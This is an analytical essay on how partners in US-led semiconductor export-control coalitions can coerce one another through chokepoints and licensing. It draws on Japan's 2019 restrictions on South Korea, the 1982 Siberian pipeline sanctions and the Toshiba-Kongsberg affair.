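# Coercion among partners in US-led chip coalitions

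## How chip production is divided among partners, and how one can cut off another

The United States restricts which advanced chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China. Japan and the Netherlands apply their own export restrictions in parallel ("joint controls"), and South Korean and Taiwanese factories make most of the memory and processors at issue. These four are partners in that they cooperate with Washington on chip supply or chip controls, though Taiwan is not a treaty ally.

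The coalition's partners supply one another, so one can cut off another. In 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chip materials to South Korea during a political dispute, although both countries are US allies. Coercion means threatening or imposing an economic loss on another government to change its policy. The 2019 episode showed that partners have the means to coerce one another, as the coalition and China do.

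Those means sit at chokepoints, which are materials, machines, chips or services that few suppliers provide and that buyers cannot replace quickly. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) emphasizes the difficulty of replacement: a country selling $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics has more leverage than one selling $10 billion of ordinary steel. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region holds over 65% of the world market. These may not all be chokepoints, since a large share matters much less if buyers can switch within a month.

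### One AI chip, from design to package

An AI chip starts as a design file, usually at Nvidia in California, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes as the largest seller of AI chips. Estimates of Nvidia's market share range from about 70% to 86%, depending on whether share is measured by revenue or units and on what qualifies as an AI chip. SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand* cites a figure near 81% for 2026 from the research firm IDC. Nvidia's engineers cannot lay out billions of transistors by hand, so they depend on design software, a market led by two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys. The market-research firm TrendForce projected that Cadence would have 32% of the 2025 market and Synopsys 30%, with Germany's Siemens third at 13%.

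The file then goes to Taiwan. TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, earned 72.5% of world revenue from this contract work in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9%, and China's SMIC had 5.4%. These figures cover all contract chips, including cheap ones made on old production lines. AI processors are made on the newest lines, and TSMC's newest lines were fully booked.

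A factory builds a chip in layers, repeating the same steps for each. One machine spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, over a silicon wafer. A second projects the circuit pattern onto it, a developer washes part of the resist away, and an etching tool cuts into the silicon where the resist is gone. The factory then strips the remaining resist. These steps include three chokepoints, two Japanese and one Dutch.

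The coating and developing machines come from Tokyo Electron, which had 91% of that market in 2025, according to the investor-research site Envalith. For the finest layers, the projector is an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts ASML's revenue at $27.5 billion, about a fifth of the $136.2 billion chipmaking-equipment market. Three of the other four toolmakers in the top five (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) are American, which is important to the legal levers described below.

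Japan supplies most photoresist. Tom's Hardware's *JSR builds first Taiwan photoresist plant* puts its share at roughly 80%, and gives three Japanese firms (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu) nearly 85% of EUV resist by volume. Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* puts the same three firms at about 90% of EUV resist. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *統合レポート 2026* (2026), the company's annual integrated report, ranks it first in EUV resist with 29.3% of 2025 shipments. Since no firm ships more than that, three firms together cannot exceed 88%, so the lower estimate looks safer unless the higher one counts revenue. Under either estimate, a Taiwanese or Korean factory has almost no other suppliers. This dependence is growing, because the newest, 2-nanometre processes use over 30% more EUV layers than the previous generation, according to Digital Today.

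The photoresist market is small. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo estimates it at $3.08 billion for 2025, about as much as TSMC takes in each week.

A finished processor needs high-bandwidth memory to be useful for AI. This memory consists of chips stacked vertically and placed close to the processor, so that a model's parameters are near the circuits that use them. South Korean firms dominate the market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50%, Samsung at 33% and the American firm Micron at 18% for the second quarter of 2026. SK Hynix's share was 64% a year earlier, but Samsung gained more than SK Hynix lost, so the Korean total rose from 79% to 83%.

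The last step joins processor and memory on a shared base, the interposer, inside one package. Ordinary packaging happens in China, Malaysia, Vietnam and several other countries. Advanced packaging of this sort is scarcer, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* lists its tight supply among the reasons for TSMC's strong position. This step also uses Japanese chemicals, since Tokyo Ohka Kogyo sells resists for the interposer and for the tiny metal bumps that connect the parts.

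Each government on this route can therefore hurt the others, though at different speeds. Factories use photoresist every day, so a cutoff disrupts production as soon as their stocks run down. If ASML stops selling EUV machines, those already installed keep working, at least until something breaks.

### What a government can actually do

The basic tool of coercion is a licence requirement. A general licence lets an exporter send many shipments under one permission. If the government switches a buyer's country to individual licences, the exporter needs a separate licence for each contract. The switch doesn't itself stop exports, but the buyer knows the government can now block any particular sale.

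Officials can also delay applications, which is subtler than refusing them. They can leave an application pending or return it with questions, without ever issuing a refusal that anyone could challenge. One minor US procedure allows such delay. Companies that want to exempt foreign technology from US rules because it contains little American technology must first file a report and wait 30 days. If officials raise a question in that time, the company must wait until they accept its calculations, and the guidelines set no deadline for them to do so.

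A partner can also withhold spare parts and servicing. Chipmaking machines need frequent and complicated maintenance, and *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis by the consultancy Capstone, points out that restricting it could degrade a country's installed machines over time. Capstone is discussing Chinese factories, but Korean and Taiwanese factories need the same engineers. Unlike an export ban on new machines, withdrawing service affects machines the buyer already owns.

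A government can also use its own market as a chokepoint by imposing tariffs. A partner's chipmakers then lose sales or profit margin in a country they cannot easily do without.

The remaining lever, held almost entirely by the United States, is claiming authority over goods that other countries make. The legal basis for the claim is either what a product contains, under the de minimis threshold, or how it was made, under the foreign direct product rule.

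### The de minimis threshold, with numbers

The de minimis threshold is the share of controlled US content above which a foreign-made good falls under US export rules. The text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the regulation of the US Commerce Department's export-control office. For most destinations, China included, the threshold is 25%. For a few embargoed countries such as Iran it is 10%. The official guidelines, which appear in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*, give the formula:

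US share = (value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made item) × 100

"Controlled" is the word to watch. Only parts that would themselves need a US licence for the same destination count, with some exceptions.

In a hypothetical case, a Japanese toolmaker sells a machine to a Chinese factory for $10 million. The machine contains $3 million of American parts, of which $2 million would need a licence if shipped to China on their own. Those $2 million of parts make up 20% of the price, which is below the 25% threshold, so the machine is outside US rules on this ground. If the US government then adds the other $1 million of parts to its control list, the share rises to 30% and the same machine falls under US rules.

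For some products the threshold is zero. Certain chipmaking tools bound for China come under US rules if they contain even one American chip of a listed type, unless the sale qualifies for an exclusion. A $50 chip in a $10 million machine would be enough.

One of these zero-threshold clauses covers a class of lithography equipment used in advanced chip production. It does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has put that equipment on its own control list. A partner can therefore keep authority over its own exports by adopting a matching control, but otherwise Washington may exercise that authority.

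### The foreign direct product rule

The de minimis calculation does not count US technology that a company used to design or produce a good, because that technology is not physically in the product. The foreign direct product rule (strictly, a family of rules) fills this gap. Under it, the US claims authority over goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

Each version of the US foreign direct product rule has two conditions, and a good must meet both. The first is that the good is a direct product of specified US technology or software, or is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The second concerns where the good is going or who will use it. A Taiwanese chip etched with an American tool can meet the first condition, but it falls under US authority only if it is also bound for a listed country, company or use. Even then, it does not always need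 a licence.

Descriptions of the rule often omit this second condition. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes that such rules let the United States assert jurisdiction over any product made anywhere with American technology, software or equipment (CNAS 2026). That is roughly the power Washington could claim, but the rules in force are narrower. They can still reach far into a partner's industry. Under one version, which covers advanced Chinese chip plants, a Dutch or Japanese machine can meet the production condition merely by containing a chip from a factory that uses American equipment, as nearly all chip factories do.

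### Telling coercion from its neighbours

Many measures cost a partner money without coercing it. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that US controls impose uneven costs on allied economies, whose firms often rely heavily on Chinese customers. If a US rule stops a Korean company from selling memory to China, the company loses revenue, but the rule targets China, and no concession by the Korean government would restore the sales.

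Protecting home industry also hurts partners. A tariff meant to move chip factories to the United States may cost Taiwanese firms a great deal, even if Washington demands nothing from the Taiwanese government. The tariff becomes coercion when Washington offers to lower it in exchange for a change in Taiwanese policy.

Three questions separate the cases:

- Is there a demand? Someone must want the other government to do, stop or undo something. The demand can be private, but there has to be evidence of it.
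- Is there a threatened loss? It may fall on companies, as it nearly always does with chips, and it need not have happened yet. A threat that works may never show up in trade figures.
- Is there a link between them? The loss must depend on the answer, so that giving in would avert or end it.

A measure is coercive if the answer to all three questions is yes. Disputes are usually about the link between the measure and a demand, because a government that has mixed motives or doesn't want to admit to a threat can give a security or trade reason for the same measure. Public statements, the timing of the measure, and what happens to it once the other side gives way all help to settle the question. Finding that a measure is coercive does not determine whether the pressure was justified.

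The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, is an unusually clear case because its text sets out the demand, the loss for refusing and the link between them. Allies would have 150 days to bring their controls on chipmaking tools into line with American ones, with a waiver if talks need longer. If they did not, ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains, Washington would regulate those tools itself through the foreign direct product rule, and could in theory cut off a defiant ASML or Tokyo Electron from American technology, fine it or seize its assets. Although the bill's ultimate target is China, it is also a threat of coercion against partners.

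The lithography exception is harder to classify. It rewards a partner for having its own export control, but a reward written into a regulation is not quite a demand. The exception would pass the test if American officials had cited it in negotiations and asked for a control in return.

### How the coalition formed

- **October 2022.** The United States restricts exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In the same year it extends to Chinese advanced-computing organisations a version of the foreign direct product rule that it had first built for the telecoms company Huawei, as the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* recounts.
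- **2023.** Japan and the Netherlands follow with controls on chipmaking equipment, after US pressure. Japan's date from 23 July, according to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*.
- **December 2024.** Washington announces another broad set of controls on China's ability to make advanced AI chips.
- **December 2025.** On the 11th, governments sign the founding declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI and chip supply chains. The declaration is non-binding, and Taiwan has only guest status. In the same month the United States allows Nvidia to sell its H200, a more capable AI chip than any it could previously export to China, to approved Chinese customers.

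## Japan's 2019 restrictions on chip materials for South Korea

On 1 July 2019 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced that, from 4 July, exporters would need individual rather than general licences to sell three materials to South Korean buyers: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which factories use to etch and clean wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a film for flexible displays). In August METI also removed South Korea from its "whitelist" of trusted destinations, which get the lightest export procedures. EY's *Japan announces stringent licensing procedures for exports to Korea* (2019) dates the decision to 2 August and the removal to 28 August.

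The dispute behind the restrictions was over compensation for Koreans forced to work for Japanese companies under colonial rule. In October 2018 South Korea's top court ordered Nippon Steel to pay 100 million won (about $88,000) to each of four plaintiffs who had done forced labour for the company, Associated Press (2019) reported. A similar ruling against Mitsubishi Heavy Industries followed in November. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims and wanted the South Korean government to intervene, but the government replied that it could not interfere with its courts. Japan then proposed arbitration and gave South Korea until 18 July 2019 to accept, according to a chronology by Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii. The licence rule came into force two weeks before that deadline.

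### Japan's security case

METI gave two reasons for the restrictions. Its announcement said that relations of trust with South Korea had been "significantly harmed", as translated in South China Morning Post's *Japan moves to curb exports to South Korean tech firms, in escalation*. METI also cited "inappropriate incidents" in the handling of exports to Korea, but would not say what they were, saying that disclosure could hinder enforcement.

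CISTEC, a non-governmental Japanese centre for export controls, inferred some likely reasons for the restrictions in *On the Revision of Japan’s Application of Export Controls to the Republic* (2019). Korean chipmakers had been sending Japanese hydrogen fluoride on to their own factories in China. These shipments came to about 4,050 tons in 2018, when Korea bought some 36,800 tons from Japan. Korean officials had licensed them, but the Japanese licences covered only use in Korea. Korean authorities had also recorded 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods since 2015, two of them involving hydrogen fluoride. Regular talks between the two countries' export-control officials had lapsed after June 2016, according to The Phnom Penh Post.

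Re-exporting a chemical that can be used in weapons is a real breach if the country that sold it hasn't given permission. But the users in China were the Korean companies' own plants, and Korean officials caught the listed violations, which is evidence of enforcement as well as leakage. These incidents also don't explain why METI acted in July 2019, or why it included photoresist and polyimide.

### Was it coercion?

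Two of the three questions are easy to answer. Japan had publicly demanded that Seoul accept arbitration or otherwise deal with the rulings. Korea also faced a threatened loss, because METI could now hold up any contract for materials that Korea's largest export industry needed.

The link between them is harder to establish. South Korea called the measure economic retaliation, but a government can retaliate for a past act without offering to stop if the other side gives way. METI denied even retaliating, saying in a statement reproduced by Embassy News that the change was "certainly not" trade retaliation.

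Japanese politicians had undercut this denial. *Economic Sanctions of Japanese Government on Korea and Their Impacts on Korea-Japan* (Furusato, 2020), a master's thesis at Seoul National University, reports that the foreign minister and the chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, both raised the possibility of countermeasures after the Mitsubishi ruling. The day after METI's announcement, Suga defended the licences on security grounds but also complained that exchanges with South Korea at the G20 summit had not yielded "satisfactory solutions", which suggests that security was not the government's only concern.

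The timing of the restrictions' removal also suggests a link to the forced-labour dispute, but the evidence is mixed. On 16 December 2019 the two trade ministries resumed their export-control talks, and four days later METI allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales. Seoul had not yet conceded anything on forced labour, so this step fits Japan's account better than Korea's. The other restrictions stayed until 2023. In March of that year the Korean government announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the plaintiffs, and Japan lifted the individual-licence rule the same month. Japan put South Korea back on the trusted list in July, nearly four years after removing it.

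On balance, the episode looks like coercion with a real but secondary security motive. It is less clear whether the coercion worked. The concession came from Yoon Suk-yeol, who became president in 2022. *Walking a Fine Line* (Wiegand and Lee 2025) describes how he made better relations with Japan a priority as part of a closer alignment with the United States. He might well have made the same concession if METI had never tightened export licensing.

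### What happened to the trade

*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) is the most careful study of the effects. Both economists are affiliated with RIETI, a research institute under METI, which makes their unfavorable conclusions about the policy a little more credible.

Raw trade figures cannot isolate the effect of the licences, because the memory-chip market slumped in late 2019 and the pandemic followed. Makioka and Zhang therefore used a difference-in-differences design on monthly data from January 2018 to May 2021. They compared changes in Japan's exports of a restricted material to Korea with changes in its exports of the same material to other countries and of similar products to Korea. The difference that emerged after July 2019 is the estimated effect.

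Because Japan had restricted only a handful of trade flows, the usual statistical tests would have made the results look more certain than they were. The two economists therefore repeated the estimate 1,000 times, each time as if Japan had restricted some other product or destination, and checked whether the real result stood out from the rest. They also compared the restricted trade flow with a "synthetic" one, a weighted mix of unrestricted flows that had tracked it before the rule, and found the same patterns.

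The estimated fall in hydrogen fluoride exports to Korea for the third quarter of 2019 is 96.8% (exp(−3.44) − 1, from a log estimate of −3.44), and exports were still depressed in 2021. In a 2023 version of the paper, Makioka and Zhang had put the fall at 87.9%, so the exact number depends on the specification, but the trade nearly stopped under either estimate. They found no comparable fall for the other two materials.

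The table sets their results beside the licence times that CISTEC reported on 1 November 2019.

| Material | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2018 | What the licence rule covered | Time to obtain a licence | Japanese exports to Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | No exemption for ordinary grades | Gas: about 50–90 days. Liquid: still under review | Down 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019 |
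| Photoresist | 88% | EUV grades only | About 30–40 days | No clear fall |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | Some new uses only | About 15 days | No clear fall |

The lack of a fall in the import data is weaker evidence than it seems, because customs categories are broad. The Heritage Foundation (2019) puts Japan's share of the world's fluorinated polyimide at 94%, yet Japan supplied only 21% of Korea's imports in the customs category that contains it. EUV resist makes up less than 1% of the photoresist category by weight, but it costs roughly $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while Korea's photoresist imports from Japan averaged about $150. One per cent of the weight could therefore be about a quarter of the value, but stockpiling before the rule and the quick recovery afterwards could still hide a brief dip. CISTEC's licence record is better evidence that EUV resist exports continued, since METI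 had approved three applications by November.

Hydrogen fluoride shows how a government can apply pressure through delay. METI had not banned exports of the chemical, but four months after the rule began, it had still not issued a licence for the liquid form, which CISTEC said was only a matter of time.

No chip factory stopped. Korean producers had stocks of the materials, and in October 2019 Korea's trade ministry said it had no reports of actual damage to production. The loss of trusted status mattered even less. Koo (2025), in *Navigating Shifting Tides*, writes that the loss forced Korea to seek individual approval for 857 more items. But CISTEC points out that exporters with strict internal controls could still use a type of bulk licence for nearly all of them, and the Korean ministry conceded in September that losing the status had not tightened controls in practice.

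### Where Korea turned instead

Korean buyers replaced some of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride with supplies from the United States and Taiwan, and turned to Belgium for photoresist. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of photoresist imports from Belgium rose by 947.5% in the third quarter of 2019. These imports had been worth only $3.9 million in all of 2018, compared with $398 million from Japan. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that Belgium had begun sending EUV resist instead of cheaper grades.

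The Belgian supplier was a joint venture between the research centre IMEC and JSR, one of the three Japanese firms that dominate the EUV resist market. Buying from it let Samsung avoid METI's export licensing while staying with its Japanese supplier.

Production in Korea grew as well. In August 2019 the Korean government announced a seven-year programme worth 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) to make strategic materials at home. Average sales at four Korean chemical companies were 38.7% higher in 2019–21 than in 2016–18, and their investment roughly tripled between 2019 and 2020. The Korean affiliates of four Japanese companies raised their sales by 55.7% over the same periods, while their parents' sales in Japan shrank every year. Makioka and Zhang rightly call this evidence only suggestive. It has no comparison group, and the Korean firms' sales were already rising before the dispute.

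Their estimates of knock-on effects are even less reliable. The estimated fall in Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands is 98.6% in the 2024 paper, but 54.7% in Makioka and Zhang's summary of the earlier version. A few postponed machine orders in a weak memory-chip market could produce swings like these even without Japan's restrictions.

South Korea's shift away from Japanese chipmaking inputs lasted. Japan's share of Korean imports of these inputs fell from 34.4% in 2018 to 24.9% in 2022, according to ministry figures in *Bolstering and Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Lee, 2023). The government programme's contribution to this decline is open to doubt. *Securitizing high-technology industries* (Koo) finds that the localisation policy met very few of the criteria for judging it.

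### Washington between two allies

South Korea asked the United States to intervene. The Japan Times (2019) reported that David Stilwell, then the State Department's senior official for East Asia, said in July that the United States had no plans to mediate. A South Korean deputy national security adviser visited Washington but got no commitment. President Trump said that dealing with the two countries was "like a full-time job", but offered to help if both leaders asked.

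At the end of July the administration urged both governments to consider a "standstill agreement", under which neither would take further steps for a fixed period while they talked, according to Business Recorder's *US urges Japan, South Korea to look at 'standstill agreement' for trade*. The agreement would not have resolved any of their differences. Three days later Japan decided to remove South Korea from the trusted list anyway. In August the State Department recommended "creative solutions" but still declined to mediate or arbitrate, according to The Korea Post's *U.S. prods S. Korea, Japan to seek 'creative' solutions to trade row*. The Congressional Research Service's *Japan-U.S. Relations* (2019) noted that some Asia specialists thought this was far too little.

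Washington put its heaviest pressure on record in this dispute on South Korea, the country Japan had restricted, after Seoul put American security interests at risk. In late August South Korea announced that it would end a 2016 agreement on sharing military intelligence with Japan, which the United States had long promoted as a way to track North Korean threats. Korea's prime minister said Seoul should reconsider if Japan restored the old export rules. This had the structure of economic coercion, except that the threatened loss was military. A senior US official called both leaders' moves unhelpful but said Seoul's directly affected American security (The Diplomat, *US Official Express Hope for End to South Korea-Japan Disputes*, 2019). In November, pressure from Secretary of State Mike Pompeo was pivotal in keeping South Korea in the pact, according to ITIF (2020), a technology think tank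 in Washington.

Wiegand and Lee argue that Washington generally behaves this way. They coded 478 dealings between Seoul and Tokyo from 2012 to August 2023 and found a US response to only 21 of them, most often over North Korea. Stilwell told them that the dispute was like a domestic fight, in which the peacekeeper usually fares worst. Their count rests on chronologies and news reports, so it will miss quiet diplomacy. Still, if they are right, a partner caught in a quarrel over chip supplies can expect American help only when the quarrel endangers something Washington values more than its neutrality. Japan's 2019 restrictions on three chemicals did not meet that standard, but a threat to the supply of AI chips might.

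### Would other partners do the same?

Japan's move was easy partly because it looked ordinary. METI used powers that every export-control office has, and it could truthfully say that it had banned nothing. Joint controls on China depend on partners having such offices, with long control lists and the discretion to delay, so every participating partner already has the means to do what Japan did.

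Agreement on chip policy would not have prevented the dispute, which began over wartime labour. No one had the authority to end it, and each government sought a ruling only on the part it expected to win. Japan proposed arbitration on forced labour, which Korea did not accept. Korea took its complaint about the export licences to the World Trade Organization, where consultations failed to resolve it. The revived talks between export-control officials could clear up misunderstandings about licences, but they could not settle a disagreement about colonial history.

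The dispute is weak evidence that allies will use chokepoints against one another whenever relations get bad enough. Furusato stresses that Japan and South Korea had quarrelled for decades while leaving their economic cooperation intact. When Japan finally acted, its restrictions covered a tiny share of the goods, and it granted most of the licences known to be at issue. Furusato suggests that Japan either meant to show resolve while deliberately sparing Korean industry, or miscalculated. Either explanation would produce much the same outcome, so it is hard to tell how far Japan was willing to go.

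The rival lesson is that such pressure backfires. Lee calls the restrictions a double-edged sword that lost Japan sales and damaged its reputation for reliability, and Seoul did refuse to give way on forced labour for more than three years. But this lesson relies heavily on hydrogen fluoride, which was hardly a chokepoint. Japan supplied only a third of Korea's imports in that category, and Furusato judged it the easiest of the three materials for Korean firms to make themselves. Much of the diversification in EUV resist came from Japanese companies producing outside Japan. JSR's venture supplied Samsung from Belgium, a Korean subsidiary of Sumitomo Chemical built a production line, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo chose to manufacture in Incheon. Production outside Japan makes METI's licensing less of a threat, but Korean factories still depend on the same few Japanese firms.

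Coercion defeats itself sooner when the target can quickly replace what it has lost. Korean buyers found other sources of hydrogen fluoride within months, but a factory that lost access to ASML would have no other supplier of EUV machines.

A single case cannot establish how often partners will coerce each other, because trade data do not record the times a government considered it and held back. Japan never refused licences across the board, so nobody knows how long Korean factories could have run without EUV resist. The dispute also predates the joint controls of 2022 and 2023. A common policy towards China might have made Tokyo more careful with Seoul, or it might have given Seoul another form of cooperation that it could threaten to withdraw.

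## The 1982 pipeline sanctions and the Cold War export-control committee

Unlike Japan's 2019 dispute with South Korea, the Cold War can show what happens when partners who already share controls on a rival coerce each other. From January 1950, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members in the early 1980s were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland and Spain.

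The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* describes CoCom as a "gentleman's agreement" with no treaty, whose decisions were not legally binding. Member governments agreed on lists of controlled goods. A firm that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government for an exception, and the government took the request to a weekly meeting in Paris, where every member had to approve it. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, about half the requests for exceptions came from the United States, although it had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo.

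The unanimity rule let Washington veto any ally's sale of a listed good, but it also let any ally stop Washington from adding a good to the list. The embargo list shrank from 285 items in 1952 to 149 in 1976, and the United States kept a longer list of its own. The pipeline dispute was over equipment that Washington wanted to restrict but CoCom did not.

### The rotor inside the turbine

By the end of 1981, West European companies had contracts to equip a 4,650-kilometre pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. The compressor stations alone were worth $1.5 billion, according to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982). In December the Polish government imposed martial law. President Reagan held Moscow responsible, and on 30 December he banned American sales to the Soviet Union of equipment for refining and transporting oil and gas.

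The ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors, the spinning cores of the turbines that drive the compressors (Congressional Research Service, 1982). This was a chokepoint because three European firms were to build 120 turbines, and General Electric was to supply all 120 rotor sets. But about 20 sets had already reached Europe, and the Soviet Union had ordered another 40 of the same design from a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique. To keep these rotors from the Soviet Union, Washington had to control what foreign companies did abroad.

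The State Department at first opposed extending the sanctions to companies abroad. It argued in February 1982 that American diplomats were still trying to get the allies to adopt similar measures, according to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions* (1982). The Versailles summit in June produced a statement that the participants soon interpreted in different ways. On 18 June Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to foreign firms producing under US licences, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1982).

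The new rule covered any company that Americans owned or controlled, even if it was incorporated in Europe and used no American technology. It also covered foreign goods derived from American technical data, or made in a plant based on such data, if any one of these conditions held:

- the recipient had to give a written assurance when the data left the United States;
- an American person or company had licensed the data or was receiving royalties for them;
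- the recipient had agreed by contract to obey US export rules.

The 1982 pipeline sanctions were close to today's foreign direct product rule. They also applied to contracts companies had already signed and to technology that had left the United States years earlier. The European Community (1982) called them unlawful, arguing in its legal comments that goods and technology have no nationality. It also pointed out that Reagan had used the foreign-policy section of the US export law instead of the national-security section, which made it hard for Washington to claim it was protecting itself.

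### Orders and counter-orders

France ordered its firms to honour their Soviet contracts. Britain's trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, forbade four companies to comply with the American embargo. He told Parliament on 2 August that the embargo was "repugnant in international law" (Hansard (1982)), and complained that the United States was still shipping large quantities of grain to the Soviet Union while expecting its allies to bear the cost of sanctions. Italy said that its companies would deliver, and West Germany said it had no power to stop its own.

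The sanctions were first tested on 26 August, when Dresser (France), a subsidiary of a Texan company, shipped three compressors to the Soviet Union. *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984) recounts that two hours after the ship sailed, the US Commerce Department requested an order cutting the firm off from American goods and technology, and obtained it the same day. Dresser argued that its French employees would have faced civil and criminal penalties for disobeying a French government order. The US government replied that the firm had encouraged that order. By 5 October, the US government had issued such "denial orders" against five more firms in France, Italy, Britain and West Germany.

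American officials worried about the damage these orders could do. Within twelve days they narrowed the order against Dresser to oil and gas technology. Two cabinet members argued for a lighter penalty against Britain's John Brown Engineering before it had shipped anything, because a full denial order "could destroy the firm", according to a news report from the time in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive.

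### What Washington accepted in return

Minutes of the National Security Council (1982) for 9 November show why the administration wanted a way to end the sanctions. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige said the sanctions were at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years as companies found ways around them. He expected Alsthom to take General Electric's business if General Electric stayed shut out. Secretary of State George Shultz thought the Soviet Union would finish the pipeline anyway, and did not want the sanctions still in force when it did. The CIA had estimated in August that the sanctions would delay full deliveries by about a year.

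Shultz had negotiated a paper with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "an agreement to consider an agreement", apart from a promise to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while the allies studied alternatives. Even this promise was weak, because several governments wanted written assurances that deals already under way would not count as new. Washington refused to include a joint study of its claims to authority over foreign companies.

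Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, announcing a victory for all the allies. France said it "was not a party to the agreement", according to *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982), a digest of that day's New York Times. The White House's *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982), a directive signed later that month, set out what Reagan still hoped to obtain. The table compares those aims with the results in the CIA's *Public Information Strategy for Highlighting Results of East-West Economic Work Program* (1983). Officials wrote the CIA paper to publicise their success, so it is unlikely to leave out much.

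| Subject | US aim, November 1982 | Position by July 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet gas | No significant purchases beyond those already contracted | A commitment to avoid "undue dependence" and encourage talks on Norwegian and North American gas |
| CoCom lists | Add critical technologies and harmonise licensing | Continuing meetings to update the lists, and work on national enforcement |
| Oil and gas equipment | Controls going beyond the CoCom list | A study of whether to control further kinds of high technology |
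| Export credit | Higher down payments and shorter loans | Further talks. A higher minimum interest rate had applied since July 1982 |

The June extension was probably meant to coerce the allies as well as Moscow. Reagan's statement at the time gave only one objective, reconciliation in Poland, but in November he told reporters that he had turned to sanctions only after failing to get an allied agreement (Reagan Library, 1982). He had a motive for saying so, since conditions in Poland had not improved and he needed another reason to lift the measures. The State Department's February argument is better evidence, because it shows officials holding the extension back while they negotiated with the allies. The United States gained a pause in new gas contracts and a programme of studies, but it did not get the Europeans to abandon the pipeline.

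### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Everyone had accepted the rule at issue in 1987, a CoCom ban on selling the Soviet bloc machine tools with three or more independent axes. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company majority-owned by Toshiba Corporation, sold the Soviet Union eight milling machines, four of them with nine axes, that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied computer controls. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine told its government that the nine-axis machines had only two axes, and Kongsberg said its equipment was for the less capable model. Both governments approved the exports based on these false descriptions.

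Japan still did not act when first asked. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA officer, reports that Washington raised the sales with Tokyo twice in 1986 and that Tokyo denied them both times. In January 1987 the United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting. Norway soon began a serious investigation, but Japan denied the charge again. Tokyo opened its own inquiry only after reports appeared in the American press and interest in Congress grew.

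Japan then acted quickly, banning Toshiba Machine in May from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. By September it had hired more licensing staff and raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five, according to a chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary. A two-year time limit had prevented Norwegian prosecutors from bringing further charges, so the government proposed extending it to ten years.

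The heaviest American penalties came after these reforms. The executive branch had taken smaller steps, such as declining to renew a Toshiba subsidiary's distribution licence. The Senate had voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports, which could have cost the company up to $4 billion a year in sales, the Christian Science Monitor reported. But the administration opposed mandatory sanctions, arguing that they would reduce allied support for better controls, and Congress did not enact any until August 1988.

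So it may have been the threat of sanctions that moved Japan. This was an imperfect case of coercion, because Toshiba was penalized despite the reforms. Pressure from Congress explains even less in Norway, where the investigation began before Congress had paid the matter much attention.

Japan did change its practice, at least in the short run. Before 1987, officials largely trusted companies to describe their exports truthfully, according to the National Academies. A year after the scandal, the Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported that enforcement was significantly tighter.

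### Does it matter whether partners have accepted the rule?

The two disputes suggest the hypothesis that pressure works when it enforces a rule that partners have accepted, and fails when it imposes a new one. A plausible reason is that governments find it much easier to agree to enforce their own policy than to change it. In 1982 European governments considered the contracts lawful and could defend them in public. In 1987 Washington was asking Tokyo and Oslo to enforce their own policy, and neither could defend a sale that a company had made by deceiving its own government.

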